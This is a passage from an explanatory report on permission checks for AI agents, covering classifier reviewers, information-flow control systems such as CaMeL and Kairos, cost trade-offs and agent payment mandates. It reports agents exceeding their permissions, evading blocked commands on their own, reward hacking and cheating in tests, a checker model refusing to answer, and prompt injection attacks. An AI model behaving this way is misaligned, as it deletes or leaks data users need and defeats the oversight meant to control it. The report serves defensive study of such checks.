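The classifier was partly at fault for the rest, because Anthropic's own instructions tell it to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Their example is that "clean up my branches" does not authorise a mass deletion. Applying this rule strictly would have blocked many more of the AmPermBench actions, along with many that the users wanted. Vague requests are also normal. In the original runs, between 13 and 54 of each product's 128 tasks ended with changes outside the limits.

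The Claude Code figures are based on only 24 overreaching actions, and the checker was inconsistent about them. In three rounds with the same actions and requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the 24.

### Would a better model solve this?

Even a stronger model can't enforce a limit it hasn't been given. Yang and colleagues also tried stronger models as checkers without stating the limits. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer every time the software requested a careful check, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

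More information about the target didn't help by itself either. When the researchers gave nine models the output of the agent's tools, the overall miss rate rose from 58 to 62 percent. Once the limits were explicit, the same output cut misses from 9 to 2 percent. For example, a command to cancel a job contains only a number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier search. Without that output, a checker instructed to protect other people's jobs can't determine whose job is being cancelled. With the limits stated, the models missed 60 percent of wrong cancellations without the output and 4 percent with it.

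This bears on Anthropic's decision to hide tool output from its classifier. When the company tried including both the output and the agent's own messages, the classifier did worse on the company's overeager cases. The two findings are compatible, because extra material may distract only a checker that hasn't been told what to look for. But hiding the output also protects against prompt injection, and Yang and colleagues didn't test attacks on the checker. Ordinary code could perhaps look up the job's owner and pass only that fact to the checker. Claude Code already does something similar. Before a command that might discard unsaved work, it checks for such work and gives the classifier the result.

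Codex's reviewer made a different mistake. In one round with the limits stated, it rated 76 of the 84 overreaching actions as poorly authorised, then approved 16 of them anyway. In 15 of those 16 cases, its explanation mentioned that the action was reversible or small. A bank employee who released a payment to a sanctioned company because it was only $50 would be reasoning the same way. Small transactions can still violate sanctions, and OFAC's case against Amazon consisted largely of inexpensive retail orders.

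### What is worth asking a person?

It may be most useful to ask a person once, at the start, what the agent is allowed to touch. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the limits stated, the agents did not overreach in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25 to 94 percent for Claude Code and from 34 to 99 percent for Codex.

Real users would do less well, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key. If a user forgets to mention a colleague's files, the limits won't protect them. Participants who could decide in advance by choosing "allow" or "never" mostly chose "ask". An agent could draft the limits from the request and let the user correct them. People seem to push back on plans, so they may read a one-sentence limit more carefully than a shell command late in a long series, but nobody has tested this.

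A person should still review some actions, mainly those that can't be undone or that reach other people. Anthropic continues to recommend manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The customers in Vorwerck's article set similar limits. An engineer at the robotics company Nuro checks code reviews before the agent sends them to colleagues, and a manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages. Anthropic presumably picked satisfied customers, but their reasons make sense, and such requests are rare enough that a reviewer can still read them carefully without getting tired.

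The prompt should then state the action's effect, such as which files it will delete or who will receive the message, and whether the user can undo it. Salerno and colleagues also suggest letting users specify whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that is refused one deletion command may reasonably try another.

Claude Code lets users require an approval prompt for chosen commands, even in auto mode, but such a rule matches only the command's text. Anthropic warns that a rule for `git push` misses `git -C <dir> push`, which does the same thing from another folder. A team that wants a person to approve every change to its main branch should set that requirement on the server, where it applies however the agent writes the command.

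## Can lists catch harm done through a series of permitted steps?

Lists alone usually can't catch this kind of harm, because the software checks each item against the list separately. An agent's tool call can match an allowlist entry and still complete a series nobody would have approved, just as a payment that looks harmless can be the last step of a fraud. To catch the series, the software needs a record of the earlier steps and a rule about how steps may combine.

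### Why banks also look for patterns

Sanctions screening checks whether a party is on a list, while transaction monitoring looks for suspicious patterns in a customer's payments over days or months. Banks use monitoring mainly against money laundering, which screening often misses because the people involved aren't on any list.

Suppose $90,000 from a fraud arrives in an account. The next day it leaves in three parts for three other accounts, which send it on to a fifth account abroad. This kind of layering uses a chain of transfers to hide where money came from, much as a chain of companies can hide who owns something. Screening checks every transfer and finds nothing. A monitoring rule could instead flag accounts that pass on nearly everything they receive within a day.

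The US Justice Department's account of the BNP Paribas case includes such a pattern. A filter would not have matched the satellite banks' names, but a review of several months of payments might have shown that those banks used their accounts only to clear dollars for Sudanese banks. A BNP Paribas compliance officer noticed this without any software, and the bank carried on anyway, so spotting a pattern helps only if someone acts on it.

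Monitoring also raises many false alarms. McKinsey's figure of up to 90 percent invalid hits is for these systems, and although it is second-hand, a high share is plausible. A couple buying a house may collect money from relatives and send it all to a solicitor the next day, which matches the rule about accounts that empty quickly. The reviewer has no list entry to compare dates of birth against, so she has to find out what the money was for. Monitoring also tends to be late, since the pattern appears only after the first transfers have gone.

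### Reading a file, then sending a message

Suppose an agent may read a private salary file and send messages. Both permissions are reasonable, since its user asks it questions about salaries and has it arrange meetings. Together they let the agent send the salaries to an outsider. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that, under either an allowlist or a denylist, an agent can read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in a later one.

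A list of approved recipients only partly solves the problem. The agent may have good reason to write to an outside accountant about a meeting but no reason to send her the salaries. Both messages have the same recipient and use the same tool, but their text comes from different sources, so the rule has to cover both the origin of the data and its destination. ToolFence applies part of this idea by checking where a payment's recipient comes from.

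Information-flow control is the general method. The software attaches labels to each piece of data and passes them on to anything made from it. One label can record who may read the data. If $R(x)$ is the set of people who may read $x$, and the agent makes $y$ from $x_1, \dots, x_n$, then

$$R(y) = R(x_1) \cap \dots \cap R(x_n),$$

and the agent may send $y$ to a person $p$ only if $p \in R(y)$. Suppose Maya and Tom may read the salary file, while Tom and an outside lawyer may read a draft contract. A summary of both documents may go only to Tom.

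Another label records where the data came from, which shows whether to trust it. Anything the agent makes from several inputs is labeled with all their sources. A rule might then allow a bank transfer only if the recipient came from the user and not from a web page.

### How CaMeL works

The best-known system of this kind for agents is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Maya a summary of the salary file.

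A planning model reads only this request, which the system trusts, and writes a short program. In simplified form it might be:

```
file = read_file("salaries")
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this", file)
send_message("Maya", summary)
```

CaMeL's software then runs the program line by line. It reads the file and labels the contents with their source and permitted readers. The planning model never sees those contents. A separate reading model writes the summary, but it has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the file can't make it send anything. The software stores the summary with the file's labels.

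Before sending the message, the software runs the policy for that tool, a small piece of ordinary code that takes the recipient, the text and their labels and returns "allow" or "deny". Maya is allowed to read the salaries, so the software sends the message. If the plan had named the outside accountant as the recipient, the policy would have returned "deny".

Separating planning from reading already prevents many attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) sorts the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97 of them, the attack needs a step that the plan for the user's task would never contain. The other 47 need labels, because the plan could already contain the step the attack needs, such as a transfer, and planted data might change its details.

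### What does this protection cost?

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original evaluation of CaMeL found a fairly modest loss of usefulness. Later runs suggest a much larger loss. In *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026), an undefended agent completed 82.7 percent of AgentDojo's harmless tasks. CaMeL completed 49 of 97, or about half, when Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. The test set-ups differed, so the comparison with the undefended agent is rough.

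Garby and colleagues' rerun shows most directly that the policies reduce task completion. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 banking runs with its policy checks off and 18 with them on.

All these researchers were presenting their own systems, so they had an interest in CaMeL doing badly. The tests also count a refusal as a failure, although a real user could sometimes approve the action. Some of the lost tasks conflict with the rule itself. If a policy forbids payments to recipients named in untrusted files, the agent can't pay a bill from such a file, however well it plans.

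Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, handles such tasks through endorsement. Before it reads any outside data, the planning model can declare that a particular value, such as the recipient on a bill, may be trusted. With its label checks always on, Randori completed between 64.6 and 75 percent of its banking runs across three models. Of 1,296 runs under attack, two failed. In both, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't detect such a forgery because they show only that the bill came from the file.

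Kairos disrupts ordinary work less by postponing decisions. Hempel and colleagues observe that an honest step and the first step of an attack often look alike until later steps reveal the difference. For example, a setup guide might tell the agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves its work. Many projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. Kairos lets the agent install the script in a temporary copy of the project and continue. If the script then tries to send a private key to an outsider, the policy stops the transmission, and a reviewer, who can be a model or a person, discards the script before it reaches the real project.

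Kairos can hold some outgoing requests in the same way and give the agent a stand-in reply in the meantime, but it has to decide immediately on a request whose answer the agent needs. On AgentDojo, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 percent, and the agent completed 85.1 percent of harmless tasks, about as many as without protection. When Kairos refused everything its policy couldn't approve, the agent completed only 42.7 percent of those tasks, with no clear gain in security.

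A bank that discovers a pattern after the money has left can't do this. But Kairos monitors the agent from outside and has to infer where data came from. Its tracing therefore relies on the agent not deliberately disguising the data, which a misaligned model might do.

Odersky and colleagues check an agent's actions before anything runs. Their agent writes its actions as a program in Scala, whose compiler can track what each part of a program can do. Private data sits in a sealed wrapper. The agent can have a trusted model summarise it, but the compiler rejects any program that would print it or send it out. In 262 trials with two models, no secret reached the agent's output. Without the wrapper, one model leaked secrets in 2 of 131 trials and the other in 11.

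Agents lost little or no performance. On simulated customer-service tasks, they did 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points better than with ordinary tool calls, but on a coding test one model resolved 41.7 percent of the problems, compared with 43.3 percent. The guarantee weakens when the agent starts an outside program, because the compiler can't check what that program does, so the operator again depends on an allowlist of commands.

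Low attack rates on AgentDojo are also becoming less informative. *APPA* (2026) left the benchmark out because leading models already resist its standard attacks without any defence. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence. APPA's system offers a blocked agent approved ways to continue. In tests on a different benchmark, none of the 720 attempted attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 64 to 77 percent of their tasks.

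### Rules about combinations and order

A simpler approach is to make rules about which tools an agent may use together. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) collects evidence about each tool from its description, its source code and its behaviour in trial runs. It turns this evidence into short factual statements, such as "this tool reads database records" or "this tool sends data to an outside service". The rules then combine these facts with what the task permits and what the agent has already done.

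In one ToolGuardian case, an agent has a tool that queries a database and another that updates projects on GitHub. Each tool is acceptable, and so is each call on its own. ToolGuardian blocks the update when it follows the query, because database records could then reach an outside service.

Ravindran and Deochake tested 20 scenarios, 12 with a single step and 8 with several. They wrote the rules in a logic language, as ordinary code and as instructions for a language model, and all three versions decided every scenario correctly. When they removed the combination rules from the ordinary code, it still got all 12 single-step scenarios right but wrongly allowed four of the eight multi-step ones. Without explicit rules, the language model got 15 of the 20 right, wrongly blocking four and wrongly allowing one.

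The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios and the rules together. Even the longer scenarios had only a few steps, while a real agent may take hundreds. But the removal test shows that checks on single steps can be flawless and still miss half of the combinations.

ToolGuardian resembles transaction monitoring because it detects suspicious sequences of actions. CaMeL is closer to following the money, because it tracks the data. A rule against outside updates after database queries may also block an update that contains nothing from the database, while a system that tracks the data could allow it.

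Tracking data is not enough when the order of steps matters. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. CaMeL's policy can check the request to disconnect the computer and the labels on its details, but it has no natural way to express that approval must come first. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, examines every path through the plan before the agent calls any tool. If any path skips the approval, CaMeLoT returns the plan to the planning model for correction.

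In one test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL was not built to express, so the result shows a difference in scope and is weak evidence of overall quality. Some facts, such as who currently has access to a shared file, are unknown until the agent acts, so CaMeL still has to check them as the plan runs.

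### When labels spread too far

Suppose the agent reads the salary file to answer a question, and an hour later its user asks it to email a supplier about printer paper. If the software labels the agent's whole memory as private, it will block the email, even though the email has nothing to do with salaries. This problem is called label creep. If each read independently has a 10 percent chance of involving private data, the chance that the agent's memory is still unlabelled after 20 reads is only 12 percent.

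Rules that control data flow can stop a lot of ordinary work. In *SPA* (2026), a system that tracks data across successive requests, switching on flow control reduced task completion on single AgentDojo requests from 53.0 to 29.0 percent. Most of the loss came from plans that would have used untrusted data in a protected part of a tool call.

An operator can limit the spread by dividing work among several agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks under different arrangements. Fewer steps became sensitive when there were more agents, when agents could contact each other directly, and when one agent, such as a dedicated banking agent, held all the sensitive tools. But five agents that can all contact each other have 10 links to monitor, and 20 agents have 190. The simulation involved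 no AI models, so the size of these effects in practice is uncertain.

No arrangement stopped the spread entirely. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to remove a label. A bank does something similar when it adds a customer to its false hit list. Either practice removes protection if it is used too freely. Clearing the agent's memory between tasks is safer, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the agent then loses context it may need.

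*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced an output and keeps only their labels, to avoid unnecessary ones. It reduced label creep more than most of the methods it was compared with and kept the labels in almost all the attack cases. But an estimate can be wrong, and a missing label lets private data through without raising an alarm.

### Who writes the rules?

CaMeL needed 28 policies for the tools that change something in AgentDojo's four simulated workplaces. Nikolaou and colleagues also count 46 functions that only return information, and someone has to label their results. A company with a fixed set of tools can manage this work, but few people would do it for an assistant at home. Odersky and colleagues needed about 1,000 lines of reusable code, plus a few hundred for each customer-service setting. Ravindran and Deochake found that most of the effort went into designing the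 rules and working out the exceptions, while running the rules added almost no overhead.

A correct rule can also fail because the software that applies it doesn't receive the rule's full terms. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a user permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly but then gives the agent a general credential for sending mail. The mail service accepts the credential, so it would also deliver the summary to Bob.

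### Steps split between agents, sessions and accounts

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a team of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents that each used CaMeL. One agent kept untrusted text away from its own planning model but then included that text, without its untrusted label, in an instruction to the next agent. The next agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request.

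Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the labels stay attached to the data as it moves. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with each agent protected separately, and zero percent with multi-CaMeL. On a test of industrial tasks, protecting the agents separately lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, those losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The researchers ran all these tests without policies on the labels, and adding such policies would probably block more tasks.

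Labels also don't track how many times a permission has been used. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who authorises the purchase of one item. The agent delegates the job to two others, each of which may buy one item, and together they buy two. The same can happen when a purchase request times out and an agent repeats it without knowing that the first one succeeded. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which an agent must reserve the item before buying it. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place until someone has checked with the shop.

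An operator also needs records that are shared across sessions and accounts. A label that exists only during one conversation can't restrict what the agent does with its saved notes the next day. The operator can store the labels with the notes and keep one record for all the accounts it runs, but it can't see what happens to data after another company's agent receives it. A bank has the same difficulty when money moves to an account at another institution.

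## How should lost usefulness be weighed against the risk of evasion?

A stricter permission check stops more harmful actions, but it usually stops more harmless ones too. Whether the stricter check is worthwhile depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and how often the agent proposes something harmful.

### The expected cost of an action

Let $p$ be the share of proposed actions that are harmful. Let $f$ be the false positive rate, the share of harmless actions that the check blocks, and $m$ the false negative rate, the share of harmful actions that it misses. If a wrong block costs $B$ on average and a miss costs $M$, then

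$$\text{expected cost per action} = (1-p)\,f\,B + p\,m\,M.$$

The term with $B$ is lost usefulness, and the term with $M$ is the damage from harmful actions that get through. An operator should also add the resources the check uses, such as a reviewer's time.

A wrong block may delay the agent by a few seconds if it finds another way, or make it abandon the task if it doesn't. The harm from a miss varies far more. When Anthropic graded the harm in flagged coding sessions, its scale ran from 0, for actions such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for actions such as leaking a company's entire source code. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7. An average over such different harms is of little use, so it makes sense to do the calculation separately for different kinds of action.

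### A break-even example

Anthropic's March 2026 error rates for auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews an agent's commands, can supply some of the formula's values. The fast filter alone blocks 8.5 percent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 percent of harmful ones. Adding the careful second step lowers the first rate to 0.4 percent but raises the second to 17 percent. We assume that 10 of every 10,000 actions are harmful.

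| Setting | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed | Better than the row above if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 0 | 10 | |
| Both steps | 40 | 1.7 | 5 wrong blocks |
| Fast filter alone | 849 | 0.66 | 778 wrong blocks |
| Refuse everything | 9,990 | 0 | 13,850 wrong blocks |

Using the fast filter alone instead of both steps adds about 809 wrong blocks and prevents 1.04 misses, or about 778 wrong blocks per miss prevented. Some checking is therefore easy to justify, but each further tightening adds many more wrong blocks for each miss it prevents.

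Suppose a miss costs $500. If the agent recovers from each wrong block by itself at a cost of 10 cents, the stricter setting, which uses the fast filter alone, is cheaper. It costs $415 per 10,000 actions, compared with $854 for both steps. If each wrong block interrupts a developer and costs $5, the stricter setting costs $4,576 and both steps cost $1,050.

Wrong blocks also do more harm as they accumulate. The agent can retry after a block, but auto mode hands the decision back to the user after 20 refusals in a session. With the fast filter alone, it would take about 235 harmless actions on average to reach that limit, compared with about 5,000 with both steps.

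The rarer harmful actions are, the more a miss has to cost before the stricter setting pays. In general, it pays if

$$\frac{M}{B} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{f_{\text{strict}} - f_{\text{lenient}}}{m_{\text{lenient}} - m_{\text{strict}}}.$$

If one action in 100 is harmful, a miss only has to be more than 77 times as bad as a wrong block. If one in 10,000 is harmful, a miss has to be more than about 7,800 times as bad.

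These figures are imprecise because Anthropic measured wrong blocks on 10,000 ordinary actions but misses on only 52 known cases of overreach. The careful step adds about five misses among those 52 cases, so sampling error alone could put the break-even point anywhere from roughly 400 to 2,500. Using the miss rates from Anthropic's invented attempts to send data out, the break-even point would be about 2,075. Independent tests on vaguer requests found much higher miss rates for auto mode, but they didn't compare its two steps, so we can't tell from them which setting would have been better.

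### Attackers make past error rates too hopeful

The formula treats $m$ as a fixed property of the check. That is reasonable for accidents, which don't change when the check changes. But an attacker looks for whatever the check misses, as BNP Paribas did with its blocked Cuban payments. If the attacker finds one command that always gets through, $m$ is effectively 100 percent for that attacker, whatever its average. Repeated attempts also raise $p$.

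Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI models, ran a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute in which people made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave as agents. Of these attempts, 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4 percent. At that rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once.

In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, attempts succeeded 0.3 percent of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4 percent of the time against the weakest. At those rates, an attacker would need about 230 attempts for an even chance of success against the most resistant model and about 6 against the weakest. Contestants had prizes to win and could keep trying, which many real attackers can't. But real attackers can also reuse an attack that worked, in which case the average success rate greatly underestimates their chances.

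Sometimes the agent itself adapts to the restrictions. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), when the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain GitHub actions, agents tried to get around the block with other commands, without any outsider telling them to.

For actions that an attacker could influence, an operator can calculate the loss with $m$ set to 1. An ordinary check may be enough if the company could bear that loss. But if the loss would ruin the company, a check's good record is a poor reason to let the agent take the action.

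### How much does the choice of model matter?

The share of harmful actions depends partly on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

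To illustrate how such a difference could affect the break-even point, suppose every run has 100 actions and every cheating run contains exactly one harmful action. Then $p$ would be 0.008 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.628 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The stricter auto mode setting would be worth using if a miss did more harm than about 9,700 wrong blocks with the first model, or about 123 with the second. Changing the assumed 100 actions would change both thresholds but not their ratio, which is nearly 80.

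Cheating rates differ even between models from one developer. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. An operator who switches models can therefore change $p$ considerably without changing any permissions. Smaller differences may be noise, since each scenario had only five repeats. Faisal reports a rate of 4.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

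The risk of evasion also depends on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated too.

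In the same experiments, 34 percent of agents cheated even after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat. A shared log of refused actions could therefore teach other agents what to try. Operators should probably reserve the full log for people and show each agent only its own refusals.

### Cheating is a rough proxy for harm

Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, which was plainly harmful. But an agent that fakes a test result may damage nothing outside its own task, and an agent that deletes the wrong database by mistake hasn't cheated.

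User reports suggest that agents often do damage without cheating. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. It put 17.2 percent under destructive actions and only 6.0 percent under reward hacking, the technical term for cheating such as faking success. The reports are unverified, and cheating is probably more common than its share suggests, because people are more likely to notice a missing folder than a faked success.

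Test scenarios may also encourage cheating more than ordinary work does, in which case measured rates would overstate how often models cheat in everyday use. But UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reads the records can miss cases. A low cheating rate also does not mean that a model resists attackers. Google's newest Gemini models cheated more than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models, yet they were among the strongest against prompt injection.

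An operator can get a better estimate of $p$ by checking a random sample of the agent's own actions, but the sample has to be large. If a reviewer finds nothing harmful in 1,000 actions, the true share of harmful actions could still be about 0.3 percent. The break-even point in the auto mode example could then be as low as 260 wrong blocks, or far higher.

### Three questions about each kind of action

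Few operators will know $p$ and $m$ well enough to apply the formula to every rule, but three questions help show which parts of it matter.

- Can the operator list the permitted cases? If so, an allowlist will block few harmless actions, so $f$ is small.
- Can someone undo the action? If so, and if someone notices in time, $M$ is usually small.
- Is someone trying to evade the rule? If so, $m$ will be higher than past tests suggest, especially for a denylist.

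| Action | Can the operator list the permitted cases? | Can someone undo it? | Is someone trying to evade the rule? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft with saved versions | No | Yes | Rarely | Permit, with a short denylist |
| Running code from a stranger's project | No | Yes, in a sandbox | Possibly | Permit in a sandbox without secrets or open internet access |
| Booking an office meeting room | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Allowlist |
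| Changing a live database | No | Often not | Rarely | Ask a person, and deny what the agent never needs |
| Paying a regular supplier | Yes | Often not | Yes | Allowlist with limits on amounts |
| Paying a new supplier | No | Often not | Yes | Ask a person |
| Sending private files to a stranger | No | No | Yes | Deny, and keep the files out of reach |

The operator can often change an answer in the table more easily than improve the check. A tested backup makes many database changes reversible. A one-day delay before a payment leaves time to cancel it. Giving an agent a narrower job can make its permitted cases few enough to list.

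An action is reversible only if someone can undo all its effects. Editing a file may look reversible because a developer can restore a saved version, but restoring it doesn't recall an email that a program sent after reading the edited file.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a furniture maker has an agent that pays its invoices. An invoice for $4,200 arrives from a timber supplier the company has used for years. The agent reads it and proposes a payment, and ordinary code approves or blocks the payment.

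The code first looks for the supplier's account number on an allowlist. A name alone isn't enough, since anyone can print the supplier's name on a forged invoice. It then checks that the amount is below the supplier's limits, say $5,000 per invoice and $15,000 a month, and that the company hasn't already paid this invoice. The monthly limit prevents someone from splitting $50,000 into ten small invoices. It also caps $M$, because this supplier's entry can't cost the company more than $15,000 in a month even if everything else fails.

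If the invoice gives a new account number, the code treats the supplier as a new payee. A person then confirms the details with the supplier, using a phone number that did not come from the invoice.

The company should screen every payee against sanctions lists, including the timber supplier. An allowlist entry records only that the company wants to do business with someone. That business may still be unlawful, and the supplier's owner may have changed since the company added the supplier to the list. The company should also check the banks along the payment route, because recent US Treasury guidance means that the risk may come from a bank it never chose, according to PYMNTS's *OFAC Warning Shows CFOs Sanctions Risk Can Hide in the Payment Route* (2026).

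The agent should not be able to change the payee's name or the payment's route after a sanctions alert. An agent that respells a name to fix what looks like a formatting problem could unintentionally evade screening, which BNP Paribas did deliberately. The code can prevent this by taking the name from the company's supplier records and leaving the alert to a trained reviewer.

A new payee needs a person's approval because fraud is more likely than with an established one. If checking an invoice takes $10 of an employee's time and a fraudulent one would cost $4,000, checking saves money when more than one invoice in 400 is fraudulent, provided the employee catches every fraud. If she catches only half, the threshold rises to one in 200. Fraud could plausibly be that common among unexpected invoices from strangers, but it is unlikely to be among invoices from suppliers the company has paid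 for years at the same account.

The number of approvals should also stay manageable. If the company receives 1,000 invoices a month and 60 come from new payees, she has about three to check each working day, which is few enough to read properly. If sanctions screening flags 0.5 percent of the payments, as at the invented bank, the reviewer gets five alerts a month.

### How payment protocols record a user's permission

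The furniture maker keeps its limits in its own software, where its suppliers and bank can't see them. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes the same problem in shopping, where a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an attempt to fix this. Google announced it in September 2025 and later gave it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for its passwordless sign-in standards. Version 0.2, which PPC Land dates to April 28, 2026, supports purchases an agent makes while its user is away.

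AP2 records permission in signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers how it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. In outline, the purchase works like this:

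1. The agent drafts the conditions, such as the acceptable shoes, the permitted merchants and the budget.
2. A trusted screen shows the conditions to the user, who confirms them with a fingerprint or similar check. This produces signed "open" mandates, which name the agent's own digital key.
3. When the price drops, the merchant signs an offer for a specific pair. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase.
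4. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and compare the purchase with the user's conditions. If everything matches, the payment goes ahead.

The list of permitted merchants is an allowlist, and any merchant missing from it fails the check. A merchant that can't tell whether an offer meets the user's conditions can require the user to come back and confirm it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to do the checking because the agent might be an attacker. It also recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which avoids the buildup of old permissions that occurs in coding tools.

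To prevent double purchases, AP2 forbids the agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule is weaker than the other checks because it relies on the agent they are meant to guard against, so payment companies would be wise to look for repeated use themselves.

A related Mastercard system, Verifiable Intent, focuses on proving what a user approved. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says it lets banks, payment networks and merchants verify this without having to trust another company's private logs.

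Signed conditions only help if they cover what the user cares about. *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that plans a family holiday for $5,000. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every payment is within the limit, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered. Wagman wants mandates to include instructions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me". AP2 lets developers add new kinds of condition, but code must be able to test each one, and it can check whether a ticket is refundable much more easily than whether a hotel is pleasant.

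OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, still asks the user to approve every purchase. Wagman argues that this safeguard shouldn't last, because an agent that always needs approval is only a faster checkout button. That may be right for groceries. But for a family that buys flights twice a year, an approval prompt is little trouble, and people are more likely to read a rare prompt than the fiftieth one that day.

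### Who answers for a sanctions breach?

The verification rules in AP2's specification cover signatures, matching records and the user's conditions, but not sanctions lists. A user could sign a mandate that permits a sanctioned merchant, and the purchase would pass all of those checks. As Eco points out, AP2 doesn't move the money, so the companies that move it must still screen the payments.

Dividing the information between mandates protects the customer's privacy, but it may leave a bank without the details it needs to check for banned goods before it pays. The Payment Mandate identifies the purchase by a code computed from the merchant's offer, while the details of the goods go to the merchant. AP2 lets the parties combine the two records in a dispute, but that is too late to stop the payment.

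An AI agent can't be liable in the United States because AI systems have no legal personhood there, according to a Gamma Law analysis reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026). Responsibility has to fall on a user, developer, platform operator or other legal person. In one of the firm's examples, an agent trying to reduce transaction costs routes a payment through an intermediary that creates legal trouble.

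For ordinary bad purchases, Wagman writes that no rule yet determines which of these parties bears the loss. She suggests assigning it in advance, perhaps to whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Sanctions law leaves less open, because OFAC doesn't have to show that anyone knew of the violation. If the furniture maker is American and its agent pays a sanctioned supplier, OFAC could pursue the furniture maker, and possibly a bank that handled the payment. A contract might require the agent's developer to reimburse the furniture maker, but the furniture maker would still be liable.

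A signed mandate would help show what happened. It might support the company's case that it had sensible limits and the agent broke them, but it could equally show that the company had approved the payee.

### The case for leaving most actions open

A mostly open default suits exploratory work whose effects someone can undo. Neither a programmer nor her agent can list in advance the commands needed to find the cause of a bug, because they have to work out what to try as they go. If the agent works on a copy of the project with no passwords and limited internet access, the worst likely result is that the programmer has to throw the copy away. $M$ is then close to $B$, and strict checking does more harm than good.

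The reports collected by Reward Hacking in the Wild give some support to an open default. Even among incidents that bothered someone enough to post about them, 40.7 percent did no real damage and 38.1 percent caused a loss the user could recover. But 121 reports, or 3.4 percent, described irreversible or critical harm, so an open default needs the copy and the sandbox.

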